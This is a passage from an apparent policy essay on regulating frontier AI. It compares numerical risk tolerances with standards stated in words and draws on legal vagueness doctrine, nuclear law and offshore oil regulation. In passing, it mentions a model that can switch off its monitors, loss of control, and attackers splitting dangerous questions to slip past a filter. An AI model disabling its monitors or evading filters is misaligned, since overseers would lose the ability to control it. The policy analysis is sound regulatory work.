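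Suppose the tolerance is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a mass-casualty attack, and a model without safeguards would create a 1 in 100 chance. If each safeguarded attempt is independent and the risk is proportional to the attempts that get through, the safeguards have to stop 99% of them:

1 − (1/10,000 ÷ 1/100) = 99%

If a more capable model would create a 1 in 20 chance of harm without safeguards, the safeguards have to remove 99.8% of that risk to bring it down to 1 in 10,000. A capability threshold alone does not specify how effective the safeguards must be.

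Campos and colleagues also argue that companies already have a risk tolerance, because their choice of safeguards implies one, but that most outsiders can't read it. Writing it down would let people object. One of their examples is a limit of a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If the risk stayed at that limit for ten years, the chance of at least one such attack would be:

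1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Many people would find that limit far too high. They would have had much less to argue with if it had been worded as an "acceptable" risk.

### What a number would hide

The main objection is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. Koessler and colleagues accept this, citing the shortage of past incidents and the fact that neither developers nor governments know enough to produce a good estimate alone. Developers know what their models can do and how customers use them, while governments have the intelligence about who might attack and which targets are weak.

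The calculation above depends heavily on such an estimate. If the model without safeguards actually creates a 1 in 10 chance of an attack, not 1 in 100, the safeguards have to stop 99.9% of attempts. A company that had stopped 99% would appear to meet its limit exactly while creating ten times the permitted risk.

Koessler and colleagues suggest two ways to counter a company's motive to underestimate risk. A regulator could check the company's estimates, or require it to use several outside assessors and give each only one part of the problem. For a biological weapon, separate experts could estimate how much a model helps with coming up with the idea, obtaining the agent, producing it in quantity, preparing it and releasing it, so that no single expert would know what the total had to be.

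That makes deliberate manipulation harder, but it doesn't protect against a shared bias. If the procedure multiplies five probabilities and each expert's figure is 20% too low, the errors compound and the result is only about 33% (0.8⁵) of the true figure.

A standard in words still gives companies an incentive to underestimate risk. As the release example showed, a low estimate helps a company that has to show that a safeguard is grossly disproportionate. But when a company's estimate is close to a sharp numerical limit, the company gains more from a small change in the estimate than it would under a standard in words.

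Choosing the number is also a political decision. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which a British standard for transporting dangerous substances treated accidents that kill 1,000 people as unacceptable at a frequency of 1 in 10,000 per year, while a Swiss standard for fixed installations and tunnels set that limit at 1 in a billion. The Swiss limit is 100,000 times stricter, though part of the gap may reflect how much activity each figure covers. Engineering can't determine which country is right, because that depends on how people value safety, money and the benefits of the activity.

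Supporters of numerical targets reply that a company that releases a model has already made this decision for everyone else. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set the limits, and Campos and colleagues want them to do so through a democratic process. This is a good reason to take the choice away from companies, but it doesn't show that legislators must express it as a probability.

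### Numbers that inform the decision

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. A risk estimate could also influence a decision directly, but as one consideration among several, so it wouldn't by itself determine whether a company may release a model. For example, an estimate above the limit might oblige the company to tell its board or regulator, or to run more tests with outsiders involved.

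Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a capability threshold that its own risk estimates suggested was too lax, if the model's benefits were large or the company had good reason to distrust the estimates. This flexibility is sensible given how poor the estimates are, but it gives up some of the advantages of numbers, because a company that wanted to go ahead could usually find one of those reasons. A number would still help outsiders if the company had to publish its reason for overriding it.

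Campos and colleagues are stricter, saying that a company must pause development if it can't make its safeguards good enough to keep risk within its tolerance. They accept that the severity of a harm may have to be described in words for now, but they still want a number for its probability.

Koessler and colleagues expected to rely more on risk thresholds once estimates improved, but it isn't clear that they have. The Frontier Model Forum still considered numerical thresholds hard to implement in 2025, and Ziosi and colleagues found in 2026 that the field lacked a stable scientific consensus. They also found that some emerging safety practices conflict with established risk management or may undermine it. The study of 12 company frameworks gave every developer a low score for defining its risk tolerance, so companies have hardly tested the approach.

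### Starting with principles and adding rules

A regulator can make some requirements more detailed than others. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, which all three GovAI researchers also worked on, treats principles and rules as two ends of a spectrum. "AI systems should be safe and secure" is close to a pure principle, while a requirement to follow a particular test protocol is close to a pure rule. For nine safety practices, from testing models to protecting their weights, Schuett and colleagues consider how specific the requirement should be and who should specify it.

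"From Principles to Rules: A Regulatory Approach for Frontier AI" recommends that legislators start with high-level principles, have regulators closely supervise how developers apply them, and urgently build up the regulators' expertise. The requirements should probably become more specific over time. This advice assumes that the risks are poorly understood and changing, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices.

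A government could easily adopt the principles in this advice without the supervision, which takes more people and money. Developers would then largely interpret the law for themselves.

It also matters who decides when a practice is ready to become a rule. Developers can always say that a test needs another year of research. A legislature could instead tell the regulator to review each requirement on a fixed date and either make it more specific or publish its reasons for waiting.

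### Whether a court would strike the words down

In the United States, a company accused of creating an "unreasonable risk" could argue that the law was too vague to be valid. The Constitution's guarantee of due process forbids laws so unclear that people "must necessarily guess at" their meaning, as the Supreme Court put it in *Connally v General Construction Co* (1926). It also forbids laws so loose that they encourage arbitrary enforcement.

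Courts have sometimes struck down bans on unreasonable conduct as too vague. In *United States v L. Cohen Grocery Co* (1921), the US Supreme Court struck down a wartime law that made it a crime to charge an "unjust or unreasonable" price for necessities. Prosecutors had accused a St Louis grocer of charging too much for sugar, but neither the law nor anything else gave him a fixed standard for working out a fair price.

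Most such laws survive, however. In *Nash v United States* (1913), the Court upheld criminal penalties under a competition law that prohibited only undue restraints of trade. Justice Holmes observed that a person's fate under the law often depends on judging a matter of degree correctly. In a 1982 case, the Court said it tolerates more vagueness in business regulation because companies can study the law in advance and ask officials to clarify it. It also tolerates more when the penalties are civil rather than criminal.

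*Johnson v United States* (2015) is the case that deals most directly with risk language. The Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes with a "serious potential risk" of injury, because judges had to imagine an ordinary version of the crime and estimate how dangerous it would be. But the Court did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a phrase such as "substantial risk" to what somebody actually did. A frontier AI law would usually be of this second kind, because it would apply to a particular model and its safeguards.

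Since 1970, American employers have had a general duty to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" likely to cause death or serious harm. In 2010 a killer whale at SeaWorld in Florida killed its trainer. No regulation covered working with whales, so OSHA relied on the general duty, which SeaWorld argued was too vague. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2014 by two votes to one. SeaWorld had recorded earlier incidents and already restricted contact with that whale, so it could not credibly claim that it didn't know about the danger. A developer whose own safety framework describes biological attacks would also find it hard to claim that it didn't know about that risk.

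Cybersecurity is an even closer comparison. Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the company under a law against "unfair" business practices. Wyndham argued that nobody had told it what security the law required. In 2015 an appeals court held that the law gave enough notice, because a company could weigh the likely harm to customers against the cost of better security. The court added that Wyndham should have seen the danger after the second attack at the latest.

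In 2018 an appeals court refused to enforce an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical testing company, to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme, because the order did not specify what LabMD had to do. So a statute can set a broad duty, but an order telling a particular company to change its conduct has to be more precise. An order telling a developer to make its model "acceptably safe" might fail for the same reason, while a court would probably enforce an order to fix a named weakness in the model's filter.

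The bar on "unreasonable risk" that New York dropped would therefore probably have survived a vagueness challenge. It applied to sophisticated companies, carried civil penalties, and used a phrase familiar from other American laws. But developers have no settled practice, so a court might think their position resembled the grocer's. Courts are also stricter about vague laws that restrict speech, and they have not settled how far a model's answers count as speech.

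European courts apply a similar principle called legal certainty. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Sunday Times v United Kingdom* (1979) that people must be able to foresee the consequences of their actions to a reasonable degree, with professional advice if necessary. It also accepted that many laws are unavoidably vague. In *Cantoni v France* (1996), it said a supermarket manager convicted of illegally selling medicines should have taken special care to find out the law, because this was part of his job.

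In a 2008 case brought by Intertanko and other shipping organisations, the European Court of Justice upheld rules that punished pollution caused by "serious negligence". The rules did not define the phrase, but national legal systems had long used the underlying idea of breaching a duty of care. "Acceptable" has less legal history. But a company that wrote its own criteria for acceptable risk under the EU's Code would find it hard to argue that it couldn't understand them.

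### "Adequate protection" in American nuclear law

A law can be clear enough for a court and still be too vague to control a dangerous industry. American nuclear law is a useful test because it has required reactors since 1954 to provide "adequate protection" to public health and safety without defining the phrase.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides what "adequate protection" means. In 1985 it adopted a rule on when it would make existing plants install improvements, which allowed it to consider cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, sued. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v NRC* (1987), a federal appeals court held that the NRC could not consider cost when deciding or enforcing what adequate protection required, but could for improvements beyond that level. The court cancelled the rule because its wording did not clearly distinguish between the two cases.

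The NRC rewrote the rule, and the group sued again, partly because the new version still did not define "adequate protection". The same court upheld the new rule in 1989 and allowed the NRC to judge adequacy case by case. As in Britain, a plant must meet a basic level of safety whatever it costs. Above that level, an American plant has to make an improvement only if it brings a substantial gain in safety that justifies the cost. Britain's gross disproportion test gives safety more weight in that comparison.

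Numbers entered through a policy statement in 1986. The NRC began with two aims in words: people living near a plant should bear no significant additional risk to life and health, and the risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of other ways of generating electricity. It then attached numerical objectives. The risk of prompt death from a reactor accident for an average person near a plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents. Americans then had about a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the objective was:

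0.001 × 5/10,000 = 5 in 10 million per year

The NRC set a matching objective for deaths from cancer. Koessler and colleagues note that it uses these goals mainly to decide whether the industry as a whole needs new requirements. A plant doesn't lose its licence just because a calculation exceeds one of the goals. Like the aviation figure, the goals leave out sabotage, because the NRC had no basis for measuring that risk.

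Leaving "adequate protection" undefined has let the NRC respond to new evidence. In 2012, after the Fukushima disaster, it ordered American plants to prepare for losing all normal power and cooling. It treated this as necessary for adequate protection, so it didn't have to show that the benefits exceeded the costs. But the undefined phrase has also allowed commissioners to disagree sharply about what it requires. In 2019 they voted three to two against a staff proposal to require plants to protect their equipment for such emergencies against newly calculated flood and earthquake risks. The majority did not think adequate protection required it.

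### Offshore oil under two kinds of law

Britain and the United States took different approaches to regulating offshore oil safety. In July 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the official inquiry, recommended replacing many detailed British rules with broad goals and requiring each operator to submit a safety case. The United States kept a more prescriptive system, in which inspectors checked equipment against lists of requirements. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people.

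The American commission that investigated the disaster found that, between 2004 and 2009, the death rate per hour worked among offshore workers was more than four times as high in American waters as in European waters. Many of the same companies operated in both, so the commission thought differences in regulation and safety culture helped explain the gap.

This simple comparison of rates is suggestive, but it is not an experiment. European waters include several countries with different laws, and the weather, the age of the platforms and the type of work also differ. Countries may also differ in which deaths they count. British offshore figures, for example, normally leave out helicopter crashes, one of which killed 16 people off Scotland in April 2009.

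The number of routine deaths is also a poor measure of disaster risk. Most of these deaths come from falls, lifting and similar accidents, and a platform can go years with few such accidents and still explode. Company managers were aboard the Deepwater Horizon on the night it exploded, partly to congratulate the crew on its safety record. The six years of data contain no disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha, so they can't show which system is better at preventing one.

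*Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, warns against simple claims that one kind of regulation is better than another, partly because disasters are so rare that researchers have little to measure. The committee thought the choice should depend on the hazard, the industry and the regulator's abilities.

Australia's experience supports the last point. In 2009 the Montara well, in the Timor Sea, leaked oil and gas for about ten weeks. The regulator relied on broad objectives and the operator's own plans, and the official inquiry found that it had approved plans without proper scrutiny. Because the goals were stated in words, the operator had freedom in how to meet them, but nobody competent checked how it used that freedom.

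### What the older regulators had to work with

Britain's factory inspectorate was nearly 140 years old when Robens recommended general duties, and its inspectors had seen thousands of workplaces. The inspectors who later applied those duties could judge an unusual machine by comparing it with many ordinary ones. AI regulators have to build this experience while competing for staff with developers that can pay far higher salaries. It helps that there are few companies to regulate, because a hundred good specialists could study all of them closely, though they could hardly cover a country's factories.

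Accident data is harder to get. Nuclear regulators can count pump failures and small leaks even though meltdowns are rare. Koessler and colleagues suggest collecting the equivalent for AI, meaning near misses, minor harms and changes in the conditions that make disasters more likely. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 supplied some of this evidence. But regulators can learn only from near misses they hear about, and the American state laws require reports of a fairly narrow range of incidents.

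The shortage of settled practice does the most harm to standards expressed in words. An expert witness on frontier AI may be able to describe only what a few companies did recently, and none of them may have done it well. Even older regimes have trouble keeping their guidance current. Löfstedt (2011), in *Reclaiming health and safety for all*, a review for the British government, called approved codes of practice a vital part of the system but found some out of date and others too long and technical. He recommended that HSE review all the codes.

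These gaps weaken numerical standards too, often more severely. Without accident data, a regulator can't check a claimed probability of one in a million, but it can still ask why a company hasn't fixed a known weakness. A rule that prescribes a particular test is easier for an inexperienced inspector to apply, although someone has to know enough to choose a good test.

### Combining duties, rules and numbers

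The older regimes mostly combine these methods, and a law for frontier AI could do so as well. An invented version might have these parts:

| Part of the law | Example for frontier AI | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | Reduce the risk of catastrophic harm as far as is reasonably practicable | The legislature |
| Minimum measures | Test for help with biological weapons before release, and have outsiders try to steal the weights | The regulator, through binding rules |
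| Conditions for stopping | Don't continue training a model that can switch off its monitors | The regulator, with ministers' approval |
| Guidance | Current methods for testing filters, reviewed every six months | The regulator's staff |
| Numerical evidence | A range for the yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 people, with reasons | The developer supplies it and the regulator can challenge it |

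The minimum measures would address much of the complaint about vagueness, because an inspector can check whether a company ran a required test without first deciding how much risk is acceptable. The measures would also protect the public against a company with an implausibly low estimate of risk, because the company would have to run the test anyway. The general duty would cover dangers missing from the list of measures, and would prevent a company from stopping as soon as it had completed the list.

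If following guidance were a complete defence, a developer could rely on a method it knew attackers had defeated, but guidance with no legal effect would give developers little certainty. A middle course is to presume that a developer following current guidance has met the standard on the point the guidance covers, unless the developer knew, or should have known, that the method no longer worked. This would also give the developer's staff a reason to report weaknesses instead of waiting for the next edition.

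A regulator could use numerical risk estimates to decide which releases need closer review, but not whether a model can be released. Suppose it reviews a release more closely if any credible estimate puts the yearly risk above 1 in 100,000. The company estimates 1 in a million, and an outside group estimates 1 in 1,000. The outside estimate would be enough to start the review, so the company would gain less by producing a low figure. The reviewers would then ask why the estimates differed. They might find that the outside group expected attackers to split dangerous questions into harmless-looking parts, which the company's filter had never faced. The regulator could order the company to test the filter against that tactic, an order specific enough to enforce.

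A law that combines a broad duty with minimum measures and guidance would cost more to run than a simple one. Companies could treat the minimum measures as the whole duty, and the regulator's staff could fall behind on the guidance. The regulator would also need to move requirements from guidance into binding rules as experience accumulated. The best candidates for binding rules would be measures that are cheap, that several developers have already used successfully, and that an inspector can check. Protection of model weights meets those conditions better than tests for hidden aims do, so the law could be detailed about theft while relying on the broad duty for loss of control.
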